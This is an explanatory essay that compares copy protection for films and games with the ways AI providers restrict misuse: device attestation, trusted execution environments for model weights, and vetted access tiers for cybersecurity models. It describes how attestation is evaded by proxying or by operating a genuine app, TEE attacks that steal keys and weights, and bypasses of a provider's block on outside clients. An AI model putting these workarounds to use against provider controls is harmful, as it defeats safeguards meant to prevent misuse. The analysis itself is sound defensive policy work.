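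Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that an attacker could use what they learned from one player to break the others. CSS was their main example. In a strong system, the attacker has to start again with each device, but one broken player is still enough to produce an ordinary copy of the film that plays on anything. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about their paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere".

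The paper's claims are more qualified than its reputation suggests. It covers works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and leaves out military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people hold. The result also depends on how well the darknet works. If people could share only within small isolated groups, even weak protection would be highly effective. Biddle and colleagues thought companies were less of a problem than consumers, since most companies try to obey the law and check their own networks. In 2002, film files were so large that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download one illegally rather than rent the film for a few dollars.

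### What a delay is worth

Copy protection can be worth buying even if it is eventually cracked. The best evidence comes from Denuvo, a company whose software makes PC games harder to tamper with. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones could be misleading, because pirates might prefer the most popular games. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted an early crack and found none. Neither price nor user ratings made a difference, according to heise's *Games*. He therefore treated the timing of cracks as roughly random, as TechSpot explains, and attributed the difference in revenue after a crack to piracy.

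A game that pirates crack in its first week earns about 20% less than it would have with its protection intact, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss is about 5% if the crack comes after six weeks, and close to zero after twelve. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, delaying the crack from the first week to six weeks after release would save $1.5 million. The average loss was 15%. TechSpot describes this as a share of total revenue, while heise describes it as a shortfall over the first twelve weeks and reports a median of 20%.

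Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, because many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Several large publishers remove it once the early sales are over. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so the results can't include sales lost to people who avoid games that use it. The results also depend on Denuvo going uncracked for a while.

In 2026 Denuvo often failed to delay pirates. In late 2025 they developed a general bypass that answers Denuvo's security checks from deep within the computer's system software, so they no longer needed months of work on each game. TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks* reported that pirates could get major games on the day of release, and that Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, was preparing stronger versions. By the end of April, pirates had cracked or bypassed every single-player game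 protected by Denuvo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*.

Based on Volckmann's figures, a release-day bypass would cause a loss of about 20%. The loss could be smaller here because the bypass needs deep access to the player's computer, which some people don't want to give to a stranger's software. Traditional cracks, which remove the checks from one game at a time, don't need that access and remained popular.

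The game publisher 2K and Denuvo reportedly responded by making some games contact a server every 14 days. VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* identified two of them as *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Insider Gaming quoted an explanation that the bypass cannot imitate this check because the answer has to come from Denuvo's servers. Someone who fully cracks the game could still remove the check, since the code that performs it runs on the player's computer. Paying customers need an internet connection to keep playing alone, and critics complained that the shop pages didn't mention this.

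### Consoles and streaming

Copy protection has lasted longer on game consoles than on PCs, because the manufacturer designs the hardware and decides which programs it will run. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in 2006, and its protection mostly held until 2010, when researchers found a serious mistake in how Sony signed its software. The Nintendo Switch's protection lasted about a year. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in code built permanently into its processor, which Nintendo could fix only in newly made consoles.

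Microsoft's Xbox One did best. It went on sale in November 2013. More than twelve years later, in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hardware attack that defeats the original model's protection from the moment the console starts up. An update can't repair that flaw either, but by then Microsoft had been selling the console's successor for more than five years.

The console probably stayed secure for reasons besides good engineering. Microsoft let hobbyists run their own programs in a special developer mode, so skilled people who only wanted to experiment had less reason to attack the console. Many Xbox games were also available for PCs, where pirates could copy them more easily, so the games could leak without anyone breaking the console's security.

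Streaming services have more control than DVD studios because they can give each viewer a separate key and stop serving an account. Many send their best picture quality only to devices that protect keys in hardware. But the film still has to appear on a screen, where a viewer can record it. Biddle and colleagues had described the same weakness in cable and satellite television, where a subscriber could use a video-capture card costing about $100 to record and share any programme they had paid for. Copies of popular streaming series still appear on pirate sites soon after release.

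Such services have nevertheless attracted hundreds of millions of paying customers, and convenience must account for much of that. Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost instead of adding security, since a copy-protected song is less useful than a pirated one. Apple removed copy protection from songs in its iTunes Store in 2009, and people kept buying them. It is hard to tell how much of streaming's success comes from copy protection, because nearly every service introduced it together with the convenience.

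### Legal support

Copyright owners also turned to the law. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits both bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. The law has exceptions, including some for security research, and the Librarian of Congress considers further ones every three years.

The leading early case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, was about DeCSS. Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, and put the program on its website in November 1999. Eight film studios sued, and a federal court ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it. Corley appealed, arguing that computer code is speech, which the US Constitution protects.

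In November 2001 the appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld the order. It reasoned that the law targeted what DeCSS does when someone runs it, not the ideas it expresses. Corley also argued that the ban prevented fair use, such as quoting a film in a review. The court replied that fair use doesn't guarantee a perfect digital copy, and that a reviewer could record the screen with a camera.

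The studios won the case, but DeCSS remained easy to find. Biddle and colleagues noted that it spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. The AACS licensing body had a similar experience in 2007, when it demanded that websites remove a leaked key. Administrators of the news-sharing site Digg complied at first, but stopped after users rebelled.

The law was more effective against established businesses. In 2009 a US court stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer, even though the program put its own lock on the copies. Central services were also vulnerable. Napster, which popularised music sharing in 1999, kept its index of songs on its own servers, so courts could order it to police the index. Later networks had no central index, but most of their files came from a small fraction of users, whom copyright owners could identify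 and sue.

Denuvo took this approach in September 2026, when it sued an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, but the DMCA lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue (Van der Sar, *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). The defendant wrote on Reddit that "everything will continue as normal", according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

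Ten days later, a piracy group behind the newer bypasses reportedly shut down, and a member mentioned legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The lawsuit may therefore have scared off people it didn't name. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, reported that demands for information from Discord, Reddit and Steam's owner, Valve, had failed to identify the defendant, voices38. Denuvo has asked the court for another 90 days.

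### How far the comparison fits a hosted model

| | Film on disc | Protected PC game | Model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret? | Every buyer's player | Every buyer's computer | The provider holds the weights; customers hold only their own credentials |
| Does one break serve everyone? | Yes, through one copy | Yes, for that game | A stolen credential opens one account; a jailbreak may work for many |
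| Can the owner repair it centrally? | Only for future discs | For new versions, but old copies still work | Yes, for all later requests |
| Can people carry the output away? | The whole film | The whole game | The answers, but not the model itself |

The first row strongly favours APIs. A DVD pirate could study a player at home for months without the studio knowing. An AI provider's customers can experiment only by sending requests, which the provider can record. The provider can also often fix a weakness for everyone at once.

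Online games are a closer parallel to hosted AI models than DVDs are. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* points out that the list of uncracked Denuvo games left out those that need an online server. Pirates can remove a check that only gets permission from a server, but a game won't work without a server that runs half of it. They can sometimes build a substitute, though. Volunteers ran Nostalrius, an unofficial *World of Warcraft* server that had about 150,000 active players when it closed under legal pressure in 2016. Distillation, which trains a substitute on a hosted model's outputs, is a similar workaround.

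Separate credentials also limit the damage from theft. Satellite broadcasters had to give all their customers, sometimes millions of homes, the same key, and changed it every few seconds in case someone shared it. Biddle and colleagues observed that a broadcaster's potential losses grow with the number of customers who share a key. If each API customer has its own credential, the provider can cancel a stolen one without affecting anyone else. A jailbreak is more like DeCSS, because anyone can try it once it is published, but the provider can still fix the weakness on its own servers.

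The last row of the table is less encouraging, because a program that a model wrote keeps working after the provider closes the customer's account. Revoking access therefore protects only against future requests, just as revoking an AACS key protected only future discs.

DRM also has an easier task than an AI provider that wants to prevent repurposing. A player only has to check whether it has a valid key for the disc, which doesn't require interpreting the film. The provider has to judge what a paying customer with a valid credential is trying to do, and even a perfect version of AACS would not help with that.

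Delay also has a different value for game publishers and AI providers. A publisher earns most of a game's revenue in the first few months, so protection that lasts twelve weeks is enough. But a criminal who wants one piece of harmful software may find it just as useful in week thirteen. Delay helps the AI provider if the provider uses the time to detect the criminal's account, or if potential victims use it to repair their systems.

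It is also unclear how much the DMCA would help AI companies. It protects locks on copyrighted works, and US law generally does not give copyright to text that a machine wrote without human creativity. The software behind an API may be copyrighted, but someone who misuses an ordinary account has not necessarily bypassed a lock to reach it. Providers can more easily rely on contracts, which work best against customers they can identify.

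The comparison is least favourable when a provider tries to accept requests only from its official app. Like a DVD player, the app runs on hardware the user controls, and any secret it uses to identify itself is stored there too. Anthropic ran into this problem in January 2026, when it blocked outside coding tools and a developer posted a way around the block within hours. The provider can release a new version with a new secret, but that secret will be just as exposed unless the device keeps it in a chip that even the owner can't read, as some forms of device attestation do.

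## Proving which software or hardware is on the other end

With attestation, a chip in the passenger's phone could sign a statement about which software is running, using a key that even the phone's owner can't read. The airline's server could then distinguish the airline's app from a stranger's script.

### How attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the internet standards body IETF, describe three roles. The attester is the device that has to prove something, the verifier checks the proof, and the relying party decides what to allow. The airline's server could be both verifier and relying party. A typical exchange has five steps:

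1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the device a private key that its hardware protects, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When software starts, a trusted part of the device measures it, usually by calculating a hash, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the software.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number.
4. The device signs the measurement and the nonce together.
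5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the nonce, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved ones.

Devices often measure their software in layers. Code built permanently into the chip measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an app. If one layer is compromised, the verifier can't trust its measurement of the next.

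The verifier's rule is

$$\text{accept} \iff V_{pk}(\sigma,\, m \,\|\, n) = 1 \;\land\; pk \in K \;\land\; n = n_0 \;\land\; m \in A$$

Here *m* is the measurement, *n* is the nonce in the device's reply, *m* ‖ *n* is the two joined together, and *σ* is the signature. The test *V<sub>pk</sub>* gives 1 if the private key matching the public key *pk* produced *σ* for *m* ‖ *n*. *K* is the set of public keys that the manufacturer has certified and nobody has revoked, *n*<sub>0</sub> is the nonce the verifier has just sent, and *A* is the list of approved measurements.

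| Condition | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | Someone changing the measurement on its way to the verifier | Nobody has extracted the private key |
| The key is in *K* | A key that an attacker made up | The manufacturer certifies only genuine hardware |
| The nonces match | Someone replaying an old reply | Nobody can predict the nonce |
| The measurement is in *A* | Modified software | The device measured honestly, and the approved software is safe |

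Every update changes the measurement, so the airline would have to add each new version to the list and remove versions with known flaws. Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a device's state can change just after it signs. A company may also want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, rather than every healthy laptop from a certain manufacturer.

### Checking the app on a phone

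Apple's service for this is App Attest. The airline's app asks the iPhone to create a key pair, and the private key is accessible only through the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device. Apple certifies that the pair comes from a genuine Apple device.

Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how the airline's server checks that the certificate leads back to Apple, that the reply includes the server's one-time challenge, and that a hash of the app's identifier matches the expected value. The server then stores the public key, and the app can sign later requests with the private key. A counter rises with each signature, so nobody can reuse a recorded request. The hash covers the app's name but not its code, so the airline relies on Apple's operating system to stop a modified app from using that name.

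Google Play Integrity gives the airline's server one verdict on whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed and another on whether the phone is a genuine, certified Android device, according to Google's *Integrity verdicts*. On Android 13 and later, the second verdict requires hardware-backed proof that the phone runs a certified manufacturer's system and that its bootloader, the program that loads the system, is locked. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that this proof depends on a key that Google places in the phone's hardware.

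Checks like these would probably have stopped the developers who connected a coding program directly to Chipotle's chatbot, because they would have needed a genuine phone running the genuine app and a way to operate it. But neither service offers a direct equivalent for a chatbot on an ordinary website.

A phone's attestation is also evidence only to the server that receives it. Here that is the airline's server, which then sends the question to the model provider. Neither App Attest nor Play Integrity covers that server. The airline can use these services to restrain outsiders, but the provider can't use them to check whether the airline has kept its promises.

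### Apple against Beeper

A dispute over Apple's iMessage shows how much a service's owner can do from the server. On December 5, 2023, Beeper launched Beeper Mini, an Android app that sent iMessages as if from an iPhone. Beeper had worked out how iMessage communicates with Apple's servers, according to Cult of Mac's *New version of Beeper Mini Android-iMessage bridge gets past Apple’s block*.

Beeper Mini stopped working within days. Apple said it had blocked "techniques that exploit fake credentials" (Gurman, *Apple says it shut down the Beeper Mini app*, 2023). In its fuller statement, Apple listed spam, phishing and the exposure of metadata as risks (Tsai, *Apple Blocks Beeper Mini*). Beeper restored the app the following Monday, but messages were failing again by Wednesday, December 13 (Android Authority, *Beeper continues to fight Apple's relentless attempts to block its iMessage service*,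 2023). Later that month, Beeper announced that it had no plans to respond if Apple blocked it again.

Apple won because every message had to pass through its servers. Unlike the AACS licensing body, which could change only future discs, Apple could change its checks for everyone at once. Each time it did, Beeper had to find a new method and explain the failures to its users. A determined group that needed only a few days of access might still have got what it wanted between blocks.

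Apple may have been sincere about its security reasons, but it also benefits when people have to buy an iPhone to use iMessage. Android users who wanted to message friends with iPhones lost the app even if they had never sent spam.

### Google's plan for browsers, and who fails the check

In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to the web. A website could have asked for a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device before deciding whether to trust them. Google presented it as a way to fight fraud.

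*Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (Tsai, 2023) quotes Thomas Claburn's report that critics thought the API looked more like DRM for websites. The web has traditionally let people choose their browser and change how it displays a page. With attestation, a site could turn away a new browser, an unusual operating system or a browser modified to block ads.

Apple already had a similar scheme, Private Access Tokens. Claburn considered it arguably less worrying because Apple's Safari has a much smaller share of the browser market than Google's Chrome. A site that requires a check loses the visitors who can't pass it, so it can keep most of its audience only if most visitors can pass.

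Google dropped the proposal that November. It cited the feedback on the original plan and announced a trial, with selected media companies, of a narrower check for web content embedded in Android apps (Android Developers Blog, 2023).

Many of the same objections apply to phone apps. A phone running an independent version of Android normally fails Google's standard device check, even if that version is more secure than the one it replaced. A phone that its manufacturer stopped updating years ago can still pass, because the standard check doesn't require recent security updates. Google also offers a stricter check that, on Android 13 and later, requires updates from the past year. On Macs, Apple tells developers to trust an attested key only if two security settings are on, which excludes owners who turned them off to experiment with the system.

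An operator can soften this by giving unverified users limited access instead of none, and Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends a tiered approach. The airline could reserve its free-text chat for attested phones and offer everyone else the menu of luggage types.

Attestation also reduces privacy. Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can reveal a great deal about a device and its user, including whether the device runs outdated software that an attacker could exploit. Google also has an optional feature, in beta, that lets a developer store a few bits of data about a phone and retrieve them after the user reinstalls the app. This helps catch someone who keeps creating new accounts, but it also means that an honest user can no longer get a fresh start by deleting the app. Some cryptographic schemes let a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without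 revealing which one it is, but they make it harder to single out a compromised device.

Attestation also gives whoever keeps the list of approved software power over competitors. Effective attestation might have defeated the patch that got around Anthropic's block on outside coding tools, but it would also have shut out every rival client. Google sells its own AI models and decides which Android devices pass Play Integrity, so AI companies that use the service to protect their apps depend on a competitor's judgement.

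### Sending model weights to a customer's server

Attestation can also let a provider send its weights to a customer without handing over a readable copy. A bank might want to run a model on its own computers to keep its records on site, while the provider wants only approved software to use the weights.

This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says a TEE separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. Nvidia has a version for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models.

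*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Imran Siddique (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026), describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed format for such arrangements. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the software that may run them. The model's builder and a custodian both sign it. The custodian operates the service that releases the key to the encrypted weights.

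When the bank's server requests the key to the model's weights, the custodian's service sends a single-use challenge. The server replies with signed evidence about its processor, its software and, if the policy requires it, its GPU. The evidence also contains a temporary public key. If everything matches the manifest, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can read it. An attacker who passes on another server's evidence should receive only an encrypted key they cannot decrypt. The server must renew its permission regularly or stop running the model and erase the key.

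Siddique tried the decision rule with two requests. The program released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. Both requests used made-up evidence and a placeholder key, with no real weights or trusted execution environment (TEE), so the trial did not test the hardware. The software also passed 91 of its own tests, which did not check the cryptography of GPU evidence.

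The bank is much like the owner of a DVD player, but the weights, unlike a film, can stay inside the TEE while the bank reads the model's answers. The provider could also approve only software that includes its misuse classifiers, so that the bank couldn't remove them. But the provider would no longer see the bank's requests unless the approved software reported them, and it couldn't compare them with other customers' requests.

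Siddique warns that an approved measurement "does not establish that the software is safe". If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the bank can use that function and the attestation will still be valid.

### How researchers have broken trusted execution environments

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its secrets, and researchers have repeatedly shown that it can fail to.

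| Attack | Year | Equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | 2018 | None | Running software on the machine |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | About $50 | Physical access |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| DDRop | 2026 | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software |
| Mior | 2026 | None | Control of the software that manages the server's virtual machines |

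Foreshadow let university researchers extract attestation keys from Intel's SGX. To protect owners' privacy, SGX signatures at the time didn't identify the individual machine, so one stolen key could cast doubt on the signatures from every machine. Intel released processor updates and renewed the attestation keys. Verifiers could then refuse machines that lacked the updates.

The physical attacks of 2025 are harder to repair. In each, researchers put a small device between the processor and its memory. Intel (2025) acknowledged that Battering RAM and a similar attack, WireTap, could expose SGX's attestation keys. Both worked only with an older type of memory, but another attack, TEE.fail, worked with the type in current servers and also undermined Nvidia's protection. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, stolen keys let an attacker run AI workloads outside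 any TEE. Earlier research had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were never meant to resist attackers with physical access. Intel did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) did not change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also ruled out a fix. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported. Schneier replied that physical access is exactly what these systems are supposed to protect against.

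Which side is right depends on who might attack. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mainly needs to know that guards and locked doors keep strangers away from it. Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. The hospital would then shrink *K* in the formula from every genuine Intel processor to those in a building it trusts, so a key stolen from a machine elsewhere would no longer help an attacker.

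This doesn't work for weights kept on the bank's own premises, where the provider wants protection from the bank itself. The bank owns the machine, controls its software and can open the case at any time. Few banks would steal a model, but a customer secretly working for a foreign state might well spend $1,000 to do so.

Two attacks from September 2026 suggest that the problem continues. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers using DDRop could replace the measurement of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others) on an up-to-date Intel system, so that a virtual machine they controlled would pass as trusted. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes forging valid attestation reports on AMD's system using software alone, so the vendors' answer about physical access doesn't apply. A timeline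 by Unmitigated Risk also lists software flaws in these systems from 2023 and 2024, and a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights.

A provider that hosts its own model faces less risk from such attacks because it doesn't depend on a customer's hardware to keep the weights secret. Sending weights to customers under attestation is probably safer than sending them unprotected, but less safe than keeping them.

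### Proving which model is running

A provider can also use attestation to prove to customers which model it runs. Customers of a closed model normally have to trust that the provider hasn't switched them to a cheaper one. With a TEE, the provider could publish the measurement of its serving software, and each customer's program could check it before sending a request. The measurement would have to cover the weights as well as the code, because the same code can load many different models.

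A matching hash would show that the model was the same as yesterday's. Customers would also need to inspect the code, or trust an auditor who had, to learn what the software does with their requests. This kind of attestation protects customers from the provider but doesn't limit what they use the model for.

In 2026, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported that a customer's program can verify a genuine server through remote attestation and still send its data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the protocol checks the integrity of the software but not the location of the server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.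 The Weight Custody Manifest also has to tie evidence to a connection, and Siddique's trial did not test that part.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

If the hardware is sound and every check works, attestation proves to the airline that a request came from its own app on a genuine phone. The attestation is just as valid when the passenger asks for a computer program as when they ask about a guitar, because it measures the software and not the passenger's purpose.

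Someone who isn't holding the phone can also use the approved app. Another person can copy questions into it and pass on the answers, or another program can operate it. Google can warn developers when other apps on the phone could control the device, but the warning excludes accessibility tools Google has verified, since some people with disabilities can't use a phone without them. Google also warns of "proxying", in which an attacker takes a verdict from a good device and uses it elsewhere. Tying each verdict to a specific request makes this harder, but a genuine app will still sign whatever its user enters.

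Attestation does make such use more expensive. Google can tell the airline roughly how many verdicts its app has requested on a phone in the past hour, and the highest level it reports is more than 50. If the airline requires a new verdict for each question and refuses phones at that level, one phone can send at most 1,200 questions a day. Sending 120,000 a day would take 100 phones, or $10,000 at $100 each. Apple's fraud metric makes it harder for one iPhone to pose as many, because it helps developers estimate how many attested keys a device has created.

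That would stop nearly every casual user but make little difference to a well-funded group. It would also not stop a customer who needs only one answer and already owns a phone.

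## Access granted to approved people and projects

If a provider can't tell what a request is for, it can ask customers about their intended use before granting access. The airline might have to describe its baggage assistant, name the people responsible for it and promise not to use the model for anything else. Until 2022, OpenAI reviewed every app this way before launch. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic set up approval programmes for their models' most dangerous cybersecurity functions.

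### How OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 apps

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, developers had to request access and then pass a second review before their app could go live. OpenAI asked whether it supported the use, how open-ended and risky the app was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It was most wary of apps that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could make an app safer by having a person check the output, limiting its length or keeping it to one topic.

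OpenAI considered extracting keywords generally safe, banned spam and judged social media posts case by case, according to *Structured access*. It often revised the details. In February 2021 it ruled out apps that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Developers who filled in the review form usually got an approval, questions or a refusal from OpenAI within two working days. Such quick decisions were probably based mostly on what the developers had written.

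OpenAI then relaxed the review in stages. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list, crediting better safeguards. Developers in supported countries could start experimenting at once, but their apps still needed review. From October 25, 2022, developers could launch an app without waiting for a decision, as long as it followed the rules and sent OpenAI an ID for each end user. On November 9 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their apps at all. In the OpenAI forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a user quoted the company's explanation that it believed a mix of automated and manual monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction".

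By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had worried most about political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Reviewers can ask only about misuse they have thought of, and an app may change after they approve it, whereas monitoring can detect how people actually use the model.

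Still, OpenAI published no comparison of misuse before and after the change, so outsiders can't check whether monitoring worked better. The review must also have become a commercial burden, since tens of thousands of developers were using the API in 2021. Three weeks after OpenAI ended registration, it released ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had discouraged its customers from building.

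Today the airline needs no permission to launch an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI still requires approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for services that pass other people's requests to its models. It can also exempt a particular partner from one of its bans, for a specific use and under specific conditions.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's approval programme for cybersecurity is much stricter than the old app review. It began in February 2026 because the safeguards against hacking were also obstructing people who protect computer systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme now has two tiers above ordinary access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI set out the following arrangement in late November:

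| Access | Who can apply | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | General models with their usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with a further approval | Organisations already in Red | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

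The tiers can differ greatly in which requests they let a user complete. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and offers through Red, completed 95.0%.

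Blue made so little difference here because it removes the filters around Sol, while Sol itself still refuses. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past those refusals. The test covered only the kind of work Red is for, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work such as investigating a break-in.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Blue applies to a named person or service, a particular organisation and project (or workspace), and particular models and products. Suppose the airline's security team gets approval to look for flaws in its booking system. The airline can switch on Blue for that team's project, but its baggage chatbot must stay on standard access because OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in anything that serves outside customers. Approval has no effect until an administrator enables it. With some newer models, the airline must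 also ask for the reduced safeguards in each request.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for judging dangerous capabilities, while GPT-5.6 Cyber has the lower rating of "High". GPT-6 Cyber also has an additional access restriction. Before sending requests, a customer has to list the network addresses they will come from. A thief who copies the customer's API key and tries it from an unlisted address should then get only an error. The list wouldn't stop a thief who had broken into a computer on the approved network, or an employee who works there.

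Individuals who want Blue must be adults with a paid plan and prove their identity. They also need at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key that they plug in or hold against their device. OpenAI turns off emailed codes, texted codes and passwords for these accounts, so a criminal can't get in by tricking someone into revealing a password. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account.

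### Suspending one user or a whole company

A safety identifier is a code that an app sends with each request so that the provider can tell the app's end users apart. The airline could send a hash of each passenger's account number, so OpenAI would not learn the passenger's name. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

User identifiers matter most when OpenAI's monitoring finds enough suspicious cybersecurity activity in a customer's traffic that the company can temporarily cut off access to its more capable cyber models. If the customer sends identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one user, after warnings and a human review, but otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. One passenger's hacking attempts could then shut down the airline's baggage chatbot for everyone, so the airline has a good reason to send identifiers.

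A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends. OpenAI is harsher about biology and chemistry. In a clear case, it blocks the identifier from its models completely, and it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier.

The weakness is that the app operator creates the identifiers. A blocked passenger who opens a new airline account will get a new identifier unless the airline recognises them, and OpenAI asks customers such as the airline to prevent this. A dishonest operator could give one person a hundred identifiers. OpenAI could still suspend the operator, but the identifiers wouldn't help it find the person.

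### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic currently separates customers without training a separate model for each group. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model and a price, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program.

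Both companies also relax safeguards on their general models, so the contrast with GPT-5.6 Cyber isn't complete. Until October 2026, Anthropic's cyber programme had one level of access, which covered some Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme now has three tiers and also covers Mythos. Customers need a paid plan or a linked account with another cloud service.

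Anthropic also limits its approval to one organisation and to the uses described in that organisation's application, according to an approval email that a customer made public, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). Anthropic monitors the activity and can narrow or revoke the permission. An administrator at the organisation assigns each programme to particular workspaces. Some programmes cap the number of users, and if a customer exceeds the cap, Anthropic cuts off the assigned workspaces until the customer is back under it.

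Access to Mythos was once much narrower. In April 2026 Anthropic offered an earlier version to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, and by June it was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In August it put Mythos 5 into its own product, Claude Security, and announced plans to put it into partners' security tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Putting the model into finished software lets customers benefit from it through those products.

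### What the provider learns and what it can do

Approval changes who is behind the requests. Suppose that 1,000 people want help building working attacks, and 50 of them are criminals. If the provider's checks approve 90% of the honest applicants but only 10% of the criminals, the ratio of criminals to honest users becomes

$$\frac{50}{950} \times \frac{0.10}{0.90} = \frac{5}{855}$$

The share of criminals falls from 5% to about 0.6% without any improvement in how accurately requests are classified, but the provider also turns away 95 honest people. If criminals prepare their applications well and half of them pass, the share falls only to about 2.8%.

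The provider can also compare later requests with the application. For example, an attempt to get past a login page makes much less sense from a company that applied to analyse malware than from one that applied to test its own login pages.

Approval also makes an organisation answerable for how its access is used. An organisation that joins Trusted Access guarantees that its application is true and has to tell OpenAI in writing if anything important changes. It is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials, and has to cover third-party claims that result from a breach of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms should worry a business with assets and a reputation, but they will hardly trouble a foreign intelligence service that set up the business as a front.

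Finally, the provider can take the access back. OpenAI may suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its Glasswing partners, as Red Hot Cyber reported. The models were back by July 1. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that, in over 99% of cases, a new classifier in Fable blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. The suspension applied regardless of how each partner had used the models, so a security team that relied on Mythos had to work without it for almost three weeks.

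### Honest applications, secure accounts and continued checks

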